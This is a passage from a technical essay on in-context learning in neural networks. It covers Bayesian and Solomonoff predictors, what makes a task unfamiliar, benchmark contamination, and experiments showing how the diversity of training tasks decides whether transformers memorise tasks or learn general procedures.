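A predictor can give some weight to every possible sequence of flips, but it can learn only if its prior favours some patterns over others. The predictor in the table that always predicts 0.5 is in one sense the most neutral of the three, because it gives every sequence the same probability, but this also prevents it from learning. Exactly half of all sequences that begin with 99 heads continue with another head, so under this prior the 99 heads are no evidence about the next flip.

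The same problem arises with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, which Ortega and colleagues discuss. Most people would continue it with 5. But the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 also gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 when t is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 29 when t is 5. Both answers fit the first four numbers perfectly, and 5 seems better only because its rule is simpler.

Solomonoff's prior defines that preference precisely. It covers every sequence that a computer program can generate, and gives each program of length l bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so shorter programs get more weight but none gets zero. The bound on excess loss still applies. If a 1,000-bit program generates a sequence, the resulting predictor loses at most 1,000 bits (about 693 nats) on it in total, even if the sequence never ends. Because the total loss is limited, its predictions must eventually become almost perfect.

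This is about as general as a learner can be, and it uses the same formula as model A, with more terms in the sum. It is therefore also a conditional model, which seems to merge the two ends of Demski's contrast. It has biases too, because program length depends on the programming language, and early predictions can depend heavily on which language is chosen.

No computer can calculate this predictor exactly, however, because that would require knowing which of infinitely many programs will ever produce another symbol. Even rough approximations take a great deal of computation. Branwen compared a program that solves tic-tac-toe with AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a prior of this kind. The tic-tac-toe program is useless for anything else, but it runs almost instantly. Breadth can require an enormous amount of computation even when it requires only a few nats of evidence.

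### Where real networks depart from the ideal

The Bayesian account describes the best possible predictor for a given training distribution, but a trained network may not match it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives an exact match only in the limit of infinite network capacity and infinite training data. Ortega and colleagues assume a close match only for the most probable sequences.

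That restriction matters most for unfamiliar inputs. Only about one in 860,000 of model A's 100-flip training sequences would contain exactly 60 heads. If a real network trained on 100,000 sequences, probably none of them would. Its training loss would hardly depend on its predictions for such sequences, so training would do little to push those predictions towards model A's answer of 0.800. The network might do much better or much worse on the new coin than the ideal predictor for its training data. The account is most reliable where training data are plentiful, but questions about generalisation are usually about inputs for which they are scarce.

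Limited computation is another reason networks depart from the ideal. One reader of the earlier discussion suggested that an agent choosing between images for rewards might, nine times out of ten, just pick the image that had given the best rewards over the last ten steps, and otherwise pick at random. Such an agent improves with experience but keeps no probabilities over tasks. A coin predictor could similarly count the heads in the last ten flips, add one, and divide by twelve. On the 0.6 coin it would lose about 0.039 nats per flip indefinitely, because it ignores older flips. That is worse than model B, which keeps improving, but much better than model A, so a crude rule can generalise further than perfect inference from a narrow prior.

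*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compared a transformer's predictions with the ideal, exact Bayesian predictions, on families of small artificial tasks where the ideal can be calculated. The gap generally shrank as the transformer trained on more prompts and as those prompts grew longer. When the transformer also had to work out which family a task came from, its behaviour still resembled the exact Bayesian average.

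Nobody can make this comparison for ordinary language, because nobody knows the true prior. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that researchers therefore can't tell whether a model is doing genuine Bayesian computation on such tasks or relying on learned heuristics or memorised templates. Any consistent predictor is also Bayesian under some prior, even if that prior simply puts all its weight on the predictor's own forecasts, so calling a language model Bayesian is informative only if we specify the prior and check that the model follows it. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) takes this approach, using the ideal predictor as a reference to test a network against, not as an assumption about how the network works.

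There may still be a boundary between general learners and conditional models in how they compute their predictions, even though the Bayesian account shows none in the predictions themselves. A network could store a separate solution for each training task, which takes more capacity as the number of tasks grows, or use one procedure for all of them, which may also work on tasks in between. Demski raised this possibility when he suggested that general adaptation might become the easier thing to learn. If training switches from one solution to the other at some point, a small change in the training data could produce a large change in generality, even though the range of possible predictors is continuous. The evidence so far comes mainly from regression experiments. According to *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026), these indicate that the diversity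 of the training tasks determines which prior a network follows.

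## What makes an input or a task unfamiliar

The coin that model A could not learn was unfamiliar only in its heads rate. Tests can differ from training in several other ways, and a system that handles one kind of difference may fail on another.

### Five departures from training

Suppose a network learns to put four-letter words into code. Each training sequence follows one rule and shows several words with their coded versions before asking for the code of one more. In some sequences, every letter moves forward in the alphabet by the same number of places, from 1 to 10 (A follows Z). In the others, the first letter moves to the end of the word. The network could then face any of these tests:

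| What is new | The test | LAMP becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Forward 3, for a word that never appeared in training | ODPS |
| The task, within a known family | Forward 17 | CRDG |
| The combination of known tasks | Forward 3, then the first letter to the end | DPSO |
| The family of tasks | Swap A with Z, B with Y, and so on | OZNK |
| The presentation | Forward 3, from a sentence that states the rule instead of examples | ODPS |

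Whether a task belongs to a known family depends on how broadly we describe the family. A rule that swaps A with Z doesn't move letters forward in the alphabet, but like a forward shift, it replaces each letter with a fixed substitute. If we describe the family as "fixed substitutions", the swap is a new task within a known family.

A new task can also come from an unchanged distribution. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with linear regression, where each task has its own coefficients. If training and testing draw the coefficients from the same distribution, a test task is new but of the same kind. The task distribution shifts only if the test coefficients come from a different distribution. Similarly, "forward 7" would be a new task from the same distribution if training happened to skip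 it, but "forward 17" is outside that distribution because training could never have produced it.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a strict definition of an unfamiliar combination. The test uses the same basic operations and input distribution as training, but no sequence of operations appears in both.

Combinations can be hard even when every part is familiar. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on two operations, one that moves every letter of a word forward 13 places in the alphabet and one that moves the first letter to the end of the word. Each problem named two operations to apply in order, and the models wrote out the intermediate word before the final one. They got everything right on pairs of operations from training. After training on three of the four possible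 pairs, they got everything right on only 0.01 per cent of problems that used the fourth.

That figure counts an answer as a failure if either word is wrong, so it doesn't show which word the models missed. On the new pair, they always got the intermediate word right but almost never the final word. Models trained on the two operations in one order and tested on the reverse order always got the intermediate word wrong but the final word right, because the order doesn't affect the final word. With only two operations and three pairs, the training also did little to make the models learn each operation as a reusable part.

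The models scored zero when an operation itself was new, but this is less informative. The problems included the operation's name but no examples of it, so the models could not infer what it did.

A task can be presented in an unfamiliar way even when the words are familiar. Tong and colleagues call an instruction unsupported if training never paired it with the intended task. In Indian English, "please revert with the numbers" means "please reply with the numbers", but a model that has read a lot of code may associate "revert" mainly with undoing a change. Their analysis suggests that worked examples can overcome one such instruction, because each example adds evidence while the instruction's misleading effect stays fixed. If every example has its own unfamiliar label, the misleading effect can grow with each example too.

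### What a model learns, from what, and for what use

Lampinen and colleagues distinguish three abilities, which lead to three questions about a model: what it can learn, from what kinds of presentation, and how flexibly it can apply what it learned. The first question separates learning a new task, such as the A-to-Z swap, from identifying a trained one, such as "forward 3".

A task can be unfamiliar because of how it presents information. Lampinen and colleagues discuss an agent that explores a room, hears a made-up name for each object, and must later find an object by its name. Instead, a voice might tell the agent that an object is "neither a dax nor a blicket", leaving it to work out the right name by elimination, or a map on the wall might label where each object stands. An agent that can learn names only by hearing them beside the object has a narrower ability than one that can learn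 them in all of these ways.

The question of flexible use concerns a gap within the prompt, between the examples and the task that follows them. A network could learn the rule "forward 3" from examples and still be unable to reverse it to decode ODPS. To illustrate more flexible use, Lampinen and colleagues told the language model Gemini Pro that f(24) = 25, f(3) = 4 and f(176) = 177. It gave "d" for f("c"), and worked backwards from "p" to "o". For an eastbound District Line train in London, it gave Sloane Square as f(South Kensington). When asked to apply the function twice to Richard Nixon, it answered Jimmy Carter, the second president after him. On the Central Line, it started in the wrong direction and needed a hint.

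Lampinen and colleagues note that "take the next one" is an extremely common function, so this exchange shows Gemini flexibly using a rule it probably already knew. It is not evidence that Gemini learned a new task, which is a good reason to treat the questions separately.

### Between the training examples, or beyond them

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls it a folk theory that neural networks are good at interpolating between their training examples and bad at extrapolating beyond them. If this common view were right, we could tell whether an input is risky by checking whether it falls between the training examples or beyond them.

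The usual boundary is the *convex hull* of the training data. For points on a flat surface, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. An image with 3,072 pixel values is a point in 3,072 dimensions, and the same definition applies. A new point is outside the hull if, in at least one direction, it lies further out than every training point.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that nearly every new point is outside. A direction can be any weighted mixture of pixel values, and in high dimensions there are so many of them that a new image is almost bound to be the most extreme in one. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about

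2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions, this comes to about 11 trillion points.

Most test images can fall outside the hull even when they are represented by a trained network's activations instead of by pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested an image-recognition network whose internal representation has 512 dimensions. When they looked at only 10 of these dimensions, at least 90 per cent of test images were inside the hull. With 30 dimensions, the share fell to 14 per cent for handwritten digits and to 1 per cent or less for two collections of photographs.

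By this definition, networks that recognise new images very well are extrapolating almost all the time. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already observed that generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when the test data come from the training distribution. The hull therefore can't separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. For a network trained on everyday objects, a liver scan is outside the hull, but so is nearly every new photograph of an everyday object. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) warns against treating everything outside the hull as out-of-distribution.

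The everyday meaning of "between" can still be useful if we describe the data differently. For example, we could mark the tip of a clock's hour hand at each of the twelve hours and join neighbouring marks with straight lines. At half past two, the tip lies outside this shape because it moves along a circle, which bulges beyond the straight line from two to three. But if we describe the hand's position by its angle, half past two is between two and three.

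Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, applied this idea to small image classifiers. Each classifier's last hidden layer had 128 units, but compressing its activations to eight numbers, or even four, barely affected accuracy. Almost all test images were inside the hull of the compressed training data.

This does not quite refute Balestriero and colleagues, who had warned that compression can move points inside the hull. For example, every corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but a flat drawing of the cube can put some corners inside the hull of the rest. More importantly, the two papers agree that being inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will get an input right. The claim that a network "only interpolates" means very little unless we specify the space.

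### How far away a test is

Distance from the training data seems to be a better guide than whether an input is inside the hull. When Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the activations to 16 numbers, about half the test images were inside the hull, and distance to the nearest training example predicted errors better than whether an image was inside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) similarly reports that ordinary test images are outside the hull but much closer to it than pixel-shuffled images are to the hull of pixel-shuffled training images.

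Comparing whole tasks requires a distance between distributions. Zhao and colleagues use total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This measure has a serious drawback for new tasks, because it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the training and test distributions don't overlap. "Forward 11" is therefore exactly as far from the code network's training as the A-to-Z swap. Their bound on test error is also uninformative in such cases, because it allows the error to increase by twice the largest possible loss.

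Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the tasks are. If we picture the two distributions as piles of sand, it is the shortest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a given model,

|error on test tasks − error on training tasks| ≤ C × W(P, Q)

Here W(P, Q) is the distance between the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, which are both distributions over tasks. The constant C is larger if small changes in the examples or the input can change the model's predictions, or the loss, more sharply. The limit on the extra error grows in proportion to the distance, though the actual extra error may be far below it. The proof covers idealised transformers, and C could be enormous for a real one because small changes can grow from layer to layer.

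Model A shows another weakness of using average distance from the training data. The distance between two coins is the difference between their heads rates. Half of model A's training coins had a rate of 0.2 and half had 0.8, so a test with only the 0.6 coin is 0.3 away on average (0.4 from one half and 0.2 from the other). A test with only the 0.8 coin is also 0.3 away on average (0.6 from one half and zero from the other). Yet model A learns to predict the 0.8 coin almost perfectly and never learns the 0.6 coin. The distance to the *nearest* training coin distinguishes the two tests, since it is zero for the 0.8 coin and 0.2 for the 0.6 coin.

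Training on a broad range of tasks and testing on a few of them thus counts as a shift, although every test task is familiar. Liu (2026) derives a separate bound for this case in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. For reinforcement learning agents, Liu splits the mismatch into differences in where the agent starts, how the environment responds to its actions, and what earns rewards. In a maze, for example, the entrance might move, the doors might stick, or the prize might be in a different place. A difference in starting positions enters the bound once, but differences in responses and rewards are multiplied by the number of steps.

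Researchers can also directly measure the effect of distance from the training tasks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) centres the training tasks on zero, shifts the test tasks away from zero, and plots the error against the size of the shift.

All of these methods need a sensible measure of how far apart two tasks are, which is difficult to find even for letter codes. "Forward 25" is the same as moving one place back, so it is only two steps from "forward 1", even though 25 is far outside a trained range of 1 to 10. For tasks in ordinary language, it is much less clear what to measure.

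### Has the model met the test before?

It is hard to establish that a task is new to a model trained on much of the web, because test questions may have leaked into the training data, a problem called *contamination*. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 exactly reproduced missing answer options from a well-known exam-style test 57 per cent of the time. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how copies of new tests spread quickly through code repositories, forums and other datasets, which makes them hard for developers to keep out of later training data.

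Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data is not enough to make the questions unfamiliar. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for problems that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for 76 per cent of the questions in one programming test and for every question in another, although they searched only 1 per cent of the pretraining text. The best of the standard filters they tried removed 6.5 per cent of these problems.

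They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by as much on the other half, whose questions the model had not seen in any form. It didn't rise on a related test. The model had become better at new inputs for one task without becoming better at new tasks. The evidence that it didn't improve at new tasks is weaker, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related test to begin with.

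Researchers also can't count on detecting contamination afterwards. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), detection methods solved only 201 of 335 test cases. Many researchers therefore try to build tests that are new from the start.

One way to keep a test unfamiliar is to hide its questions, as *M-GATE* (2026) does for grammar and translation. But Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that this blocks only one of five ways answers can leak. The model may also have trained on the documents behind the questions, or on later reports of how an event turned out. The questions may follow a familiar pattern, or the model may find the answers during the test.

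Another way to test a model on unfamiliar inputs is to use material from after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) regularly measures how well models predict newly published text. A model cannot have trained on these later events or documents, but new questions can still follow patterns in its training data, and an agent with web access can look up the answers.

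Altering a test helps detect whether a model relies on patterns. Angulo and colleagues cite models that did well on newly written word problems but often failed when researchers changed the names or numbers or added an irrelevant clause. They recommend choosing the alterations before scoring the models, and reporting results on both the original and altered versions. A more drastic alteration is to change the rules themselves so that the familiar answer is wrong, as in nostalgebraist's fake arithmetics.

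Researchers can also invent the material, even an entire language. Shifting each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet is a popular code online, so a language model's training data probably included it. An experimenter could instead shuffle the alphabet at random and shift each letter three places forward in the new order. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders, so the training data almost certainly did not include the chosen one, and the model would have to get it from the prompt. Moving three places along a list would still be familiar, just as an invented language may combine new words with familiar kinds of grammar.

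## Which training produces a general learner

When researchers generate every training task, they know exactly which tasks are new to a network. They can also change the number or variety of training tasks without changing anything else. These experiments use small networks and artificial tasks, but they are the most direct evidence of what makes a network learn to learn.

### Scrambled digits

Kirsch and colleagues, whose four classes run from memorisation to learning to learn, made their tasks from MNIST, a collection of pictures of handwritten digits. For each task they drew a random matrix and used it to replace every pixel in each picture with a weighted mixture of all that picture's original pixels. They also shuffled the ten labels, so that in one task every 3 might count as an 8. The new pictures look like noise to a person, but a system can still learn the task from examples because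 the same scrambling applies to every picture in it.

They trained transformers on sequences of 100 labelled pictures, all from one task, and had them predict each label from the pairs before it. With few training tasks, the networks memorised the tasks. They labelled even the first picture of a trained task well and did not improve after that. They could do this because the matrix leaves a recognisable trace in every picture, much like the number printed in the corner of the animal pictures. With more tasks, accuracy rose over the course of a sequence, but only on trained tasks. Once there were at least 8,192 tasks, it also rose on new ones, including tasks made from pictures of clothing.

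A plain classifier, which sees one picture at a time and no examples, could fit a number of tasks roughly proportional to its size. A large enough transformer could handle a seemingly unlimited number, presumably because it no longer had to store the tasks.

The next table shows the accuracy of a transformer trained only on scrambled MNIST on five datasets after 99 examples. Guessing would score about 10 per cent. For comparison, the last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier whose weights were updated once on each of the 99 examples.

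| Pictures | Transformer, weights fixed | Classifier, weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR10 (colour photographs) | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The result for clothing is strong evidence of general learning, since transformers trained directly on scrambled pictures of clothing did no better. The result for photographs is much weaker, but 99 examples are very few for learning to recognise them from scratch. When Kirsch and colleagues passed the photographs through a network that already recognised photographs before giving them to the transformer, accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45 per cent. The transformer had still trained only on MNIST, so its learning procedure was not the main limit on accuracy.

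Even with enough tasks, an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, reached only 25.4 per cent on MNIST. Kirsch and colleagues varied the designs and sizes of their networks and found that success depended mainly on the size of the memory, meaning the activations that can carry information from the examples to the next prediction. Networks with equally large memories did about equally well, even when they had very different numbers of weights. This makes sense if what a network learns about a new task has to fit into its activations.

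Training could also stall. In a run with 65,536 tasks made from pictures of clothing, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During the stall, the network learned small accidental regularities in its training data and its loss on new tasks rose, so anybody who stopped the run then would have concluded that it could not generalise. More tasks made the stall longer. Larger batches shortened it, and keeping the same label order in part of each batch removed it. Kirsch and colleagues think that a little memorisation helps general learning start, and that natural data such as language may contain easy sub-tasks that help in the same way.

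### Two predictors for the same examples

Improvement on new tasks shows that a network has learned something general, but not what it has learned. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem for which they could calculate the best possible predictions. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each input x is also a list of eight numbers, and the output is

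y = w · x + noise

where w · x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A prompt contains up to 16 pairs of x and y from one task, and the network predicts each y from the pairs before it.

The researchers drew M tasks from a bell curve centred on zero and trained on only those, with fresh inputs and noise each time. The best predictor for this training data estimates w as a weighted average of the trained tasks:

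ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the Bayesian average over tasks again, with equal prior weights, so it amounts to task identification, although several of the papers call it memorisation. The best predictor for *all* tasks from the bell curve, trained or not, is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits the examples directly, pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, and does not use the trained tasks.

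Suppose w is a single number, the slope of a line. Training contained only the slopes 0.5 and 2, the noise variance is 0.25, and a new task has slope 1.5. The prompt gives the points (1, 1.6) and (2, 2.9). The squared errors total 4.82 for slope 0.5 and 1.37 for slope 2, so slope 2 gets about 1,000 times as much weight, and the weighted average is almost exactly 2. Ridge regression estimates 7.4/5.25, or about 1.41. At x = 3, the weighted average predicts 6.0 and ridge regression predicts 4.2, while the true line is at 4.5. The weighted average fails because it gives weight only to the two slopes in training, just as the coin predictor gave weight only to two heads rates.

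Raventós and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of each predictor. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the weighted average. As the number of tasks grew, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. To test whether the transformer had simply trained too little to learn so many tasks, the researchers doubled and then quadrupled the training data without adding tasks. If too little training were the reason, the extra data should have brought the transformer closer to the weighted average. It did so up to 16,384 tasks, but from 32,768 tasks onwards it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression.

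Even in the smallest of these training runs, each of 32,768 tasks would have come up about 3,900 times. The weighted average would have achieved a lower training loss than the network did, but it did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. The network therefore gave up some accuracy on its training tasks for a solution that worked on new ones. It also did better on new tasks than a weighted average blurred by the best possible amount, so it had not merely stored the training tasks imprecisely.

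Training on more data is therefore not enough. Below the threshold, extra data without extra tasks made the transformer worse at new tasks.

### Leaving out part of the range

The new tasks in this experiment came from the same bell curve as the trained ones, so they were new but not unusual. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was a linear function defined by a list of ten numbers, w. They kept the overall size of w fixed, so every task is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space. Training tasks came only from within a certain angle of one pole. On a globe, an angle of 90 degrees from the North Pole covers the northern hemisphere, and 120 degrees reaches down to 30 degrees south.

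Transformers trained on less than about 120 degrees did well only inside their training region. Those trained on more did about equally well everywhere, including close to the opposite pole. With noisy examples, the threshold was about 135 degrees.

The ideal predictor for the training data could not have done this, because it can at best choose a task on the edge of the region. Transformers trained on as little as 45 degrees already beat this predictor near the opposite pole, though they were still far from accurate there. As in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues, networks generalised better because they departed from the ideal predictor for their training data.

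A training region that extends 120 degrees from one pole covers three quarters of an ordinary globe, but about 94 per cent of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere, because most of that surface lies near the equator. At 135 degrees, it covers more than 99 per cent. Measured by share of the surface, the networks that generalised everywhere had therefore trained on nearly the whole range. However, the threshold also stayed near 120 degrees in three dimensions, so it seems to depend on the angle and not on the share of tasks covered. With training up to 120 degrees, the tasks at the opposite pole were still 60 degrees from the nearest training task.

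To see how spread interacts with number, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 transformers, varying the angle from 15 to 180 degrees and the number of distinct tasks from 4 to 2,048. The resulting *phase diagram*, a map of how the networks behaved under each combination, has three regions:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the training region | New tasks near the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | poor | poor |
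| Many, from a narrow region | good | poor |
| Many, from a wide region | good | good |

The number of tasks needed depended on the angle. Training on a few tasks scattered over a wide region gave poor results even within that region, which suggests that tasks also need to be fairly close together. Neither the number of tasks nor their spread is therefore enough on its own to predict whether a network will generalise.

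A wide spread of training tasks does not protect against every kind of change. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to every training task. Their own experiments did not test this case, because no task is at right angles to every task in a region around the pole, however small the region. They also cite failures when the distribution of the inputs changed. When they left out a region of inputs instead of tasks, a wider training region helped, but the improvement was much less regular.

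*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) gives theoretical support for the main finding. In its simplified setting, sufficiently diverse training lets a network generalise to tasks that had zero probability in training. Experiments with GPT-2-style transformers were consistent with this.

### A race between two solutions

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated where such a switch should occur in a very simple network, a single attention layer without the usual non-linear steps. They compared its error on new tasks with its error on trained ones. Let κ be the number of training tasks divided by the number of entries in w. With long prompts and plenty of training data, the gap between the two errors is

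proportional to 1 − κ if κ < 1, and zero if κ > 1

The gap closes once there are as many training tasks as entries in w. With fewer tasks, some directions have no training task pointing in them, so training provides no evidence about them. A predictor that relied on stored tasks would need exponentially many to close the gap.

For eight entries, the formula predicts the switch at eight tasks, but the full transformer needed more than 16,000. The simple layer cannot compute the weighted average over stored tasks, so it has no strong alternative to general learning. The theory better predicts how the threshold grows. When Raventós and colleagues increased the number of entries from 8 to 16 and then 32, the transformer's threshold roughly doubled each time, from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶ tasks. That is around 2,000 tasks per entry, which is modest given that the space of possible tasks grows exponentially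 with the number of entries.

Full transformers may switch because they run out of room to store tasks. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested this in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, using a small transformer that had to label items. Each item had a permanent label, but the prompt also contained a labelled copy of the item, so the network could either memorise the labels or look for the copy. It memorised the labels when there were well under 10,000 items and learned to use the prompt when there were well over 10,000.

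It had not run out of room. The part of the network that stores labels was able to memorise as many as 50,000 items when trained alone. It just took longer when there were more of them. Memorising K items took a time proportional to about K^0.7, while learning to use a prompt of N items took a time proportional to N. The switch should occur where the two times are equal, at a number of items K* that satisfies

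K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43

Doubling the length of the prompt should multiply the threshold by about 2.7, because a longer prompt delays general learning and gives the model more time to memorise instead. In the experiments, the threshold grew as prompt length to the power of 1.41, very close to the prediction.

Whichever solution develops first removes most of the loss, which leaves little pressure to develop the other. This also explains why chance matters near the threshold. How soon a network learns to use the prompt depends very strongly on its random initial weights. In about 250 runs with 9,666 items, networks tended to learn it either fairly early or never. Kirsch and colleagues had seen a similar split near 6,000 tasks, where some runs ended with a general solution and others, with identical settings, ended with memorisation or task identification.

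Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out that capacity matters in other networks. Raventós and colleagues found a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, in a smaller transformer, and the threshold rose when they made that transformer wider or deeper. This fits either explanation, since a larger network may have room for more tasks or may memorise them faster. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

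### General learning can fade

A network that learns to use the examples in its prompt may not keep doing so as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on pictures of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled pictures and one to label, and some of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled one. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or copy them from the prompt. To see which method a network was using, the researchers tested it on prompts with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying from the prompt could beat chance.

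Accuracy on these prompts first rose and later declined, even though the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, while most of the new runs lasted 50 million. Developers who watched only the training loss would not have noticed that the network was losing its ability to use new labels.

Deeper networks did not reliably avoid the problem. Training on more characters and using wider networks each slowed the decline. Making some characters moderately more common than others postponed it. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it for as long as the runs lasted, but the networks then memorised few or no labels.

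Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that a method using both memory and the prompt replaced copying. Suppose that training always gave character X the label 24 and character Y the label 25, and a prompt swaps the two. Early in training, a network follows the prompt and labels X as 25. Much later, it labels X as 24 from memory, but it can do this only if 24 appears somewhere in the prompt. The two methods share parts of the network, and the slow growth of the later method helps the earlier one to appear. Copying persisted when the prompt contained exactly the same picture as the question, instead of another drawing of the same character. This supports the 2023 paper's suggestion that copying is eventually replaced because matching two different drawings is never perfect.

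Nguyen and Reddy offer another explanation. In their model, memorisation continues very slowly after the network has learned to use the prompt. Once the network has memorised enough, it no longer needs the part that uses the prompt to fit the training data, so a penalty on large weights shrinks that part. This explanation is incomplete, because the ability faded without any such penalty in the 2023 experiments.

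*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader account, treating training as a choice between a predictor for the trained tasks and a predictor for the whole range of tasks they came from. Training favours the general predictor at first because it is simpler. The other predictor fits the trained tasks better, and this advantage can outweigh its complexity as data accumulate. With three adjustable parameters, the account closely predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training in three settings: drawing balls from urns, linear regression, and labelling items. It also predicts that the time before the trained-task predictor replaces the general one grows more than proportionally with the number of trained tasks.

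It is unsettled whether more tasks can make general learning permanent or only make it last longer. In the mathematical model of *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), the general solution lasts longer when tasks are more diverse but eventually disappears. If real networks behave like this, the measured diversity threshold depends partly on when training stopped. But when Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformer for four times as long, up to 2 million steps, its threshold didn't move. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also hypothesises that above a critical diversity a network never starts to memorise. No finite experiment can completely settle this, because a decline could still begin after the experiment ends.

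### How sharp the boundaries are

These experiments suggest that there can be a boundary in how networks compute their predictions, a possibility the Bayesian account left open. Networks tend to end up near one of two identifiable solutions, and training runs near the threshold often split between them, with few in between.

The boundary is less sharp in the networks' performance. Raventós and colleagues found that their transformers' performance changed smoothly as the number of tasks rose from 64 to 32,768. They inferred a sharp switch only in the limit of unlimited training on each task. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, the change was abrupt for digits but much smoother for clothing. Wurgaft and colleagues model a network's predictions as a weighted average of the two predictors, so in their model a network can be partly a general learner.

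The boundary's location also depends on prompt length, noise level, network size and the penalty on the network's weights. Each boundary concerns one family of tasks. A transformer that switches to ridge regression has become general about linear functions, but the switch is no evidence that it could learn a non-linear function from its prompt. Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions in transformers trained on certain non-linear functions, but those networks were trained separately. So there seem to be many boundaries between specific pairs of solutions, and no single point at which a system becomes a general learner.

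### Why language may be different

None of these thresholds can be applied directly to a language model, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in ordinary text. A page of a cookbook might contain one task or hundreds, depending on whether converting ounces to grams and guessing the next ingredient count as separate tasks. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Some tasks also occur far more often in text than others, whereas most of these experiments used every task equally often. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network trained on skewed data memorised the common items and used the prompt for the rare ones. A language model could similarly be well past the threshold for one kind of task and well short of it for another, and its average score would not show this. Nguyen and Reddy point out that natural tasks may have no clear distinction between memorising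 and generalising.

Language models may be less at risk of losing the ability to use new labels, because text has a huge number of distinct items and a skewed distribution, both of which delayed the loss in the 2023 experiments. The ability also faded in those experiments when the items were built from a language model's representations of tokens, but the researchers did not test a large language model.

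There is some reason to expect this pattern to hold beyond linear regression. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports that more diverse training also narrows the gap between trained and new tasks for a class of non-linear functions. Raventós and colleagues argue that, since a moderate number of tasks was enough for linear regression, language models may well be able to learn tasks quite unlike their training text. That is a reasonable hope, but *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, notes that the evidence covers much narrower settings than in-context learning in general. Learning a linear function requires estimating a few numbers in a fixed form, whereas a new language task may also require the model to work out the form.

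## What the network computes in each case

A network that identifies trained tasks may use different mechanisms from one that learns new tasks, or the same mechanisms with different contents. Researchers study this by switching off parts of a transformer or copying activations from one run into another.

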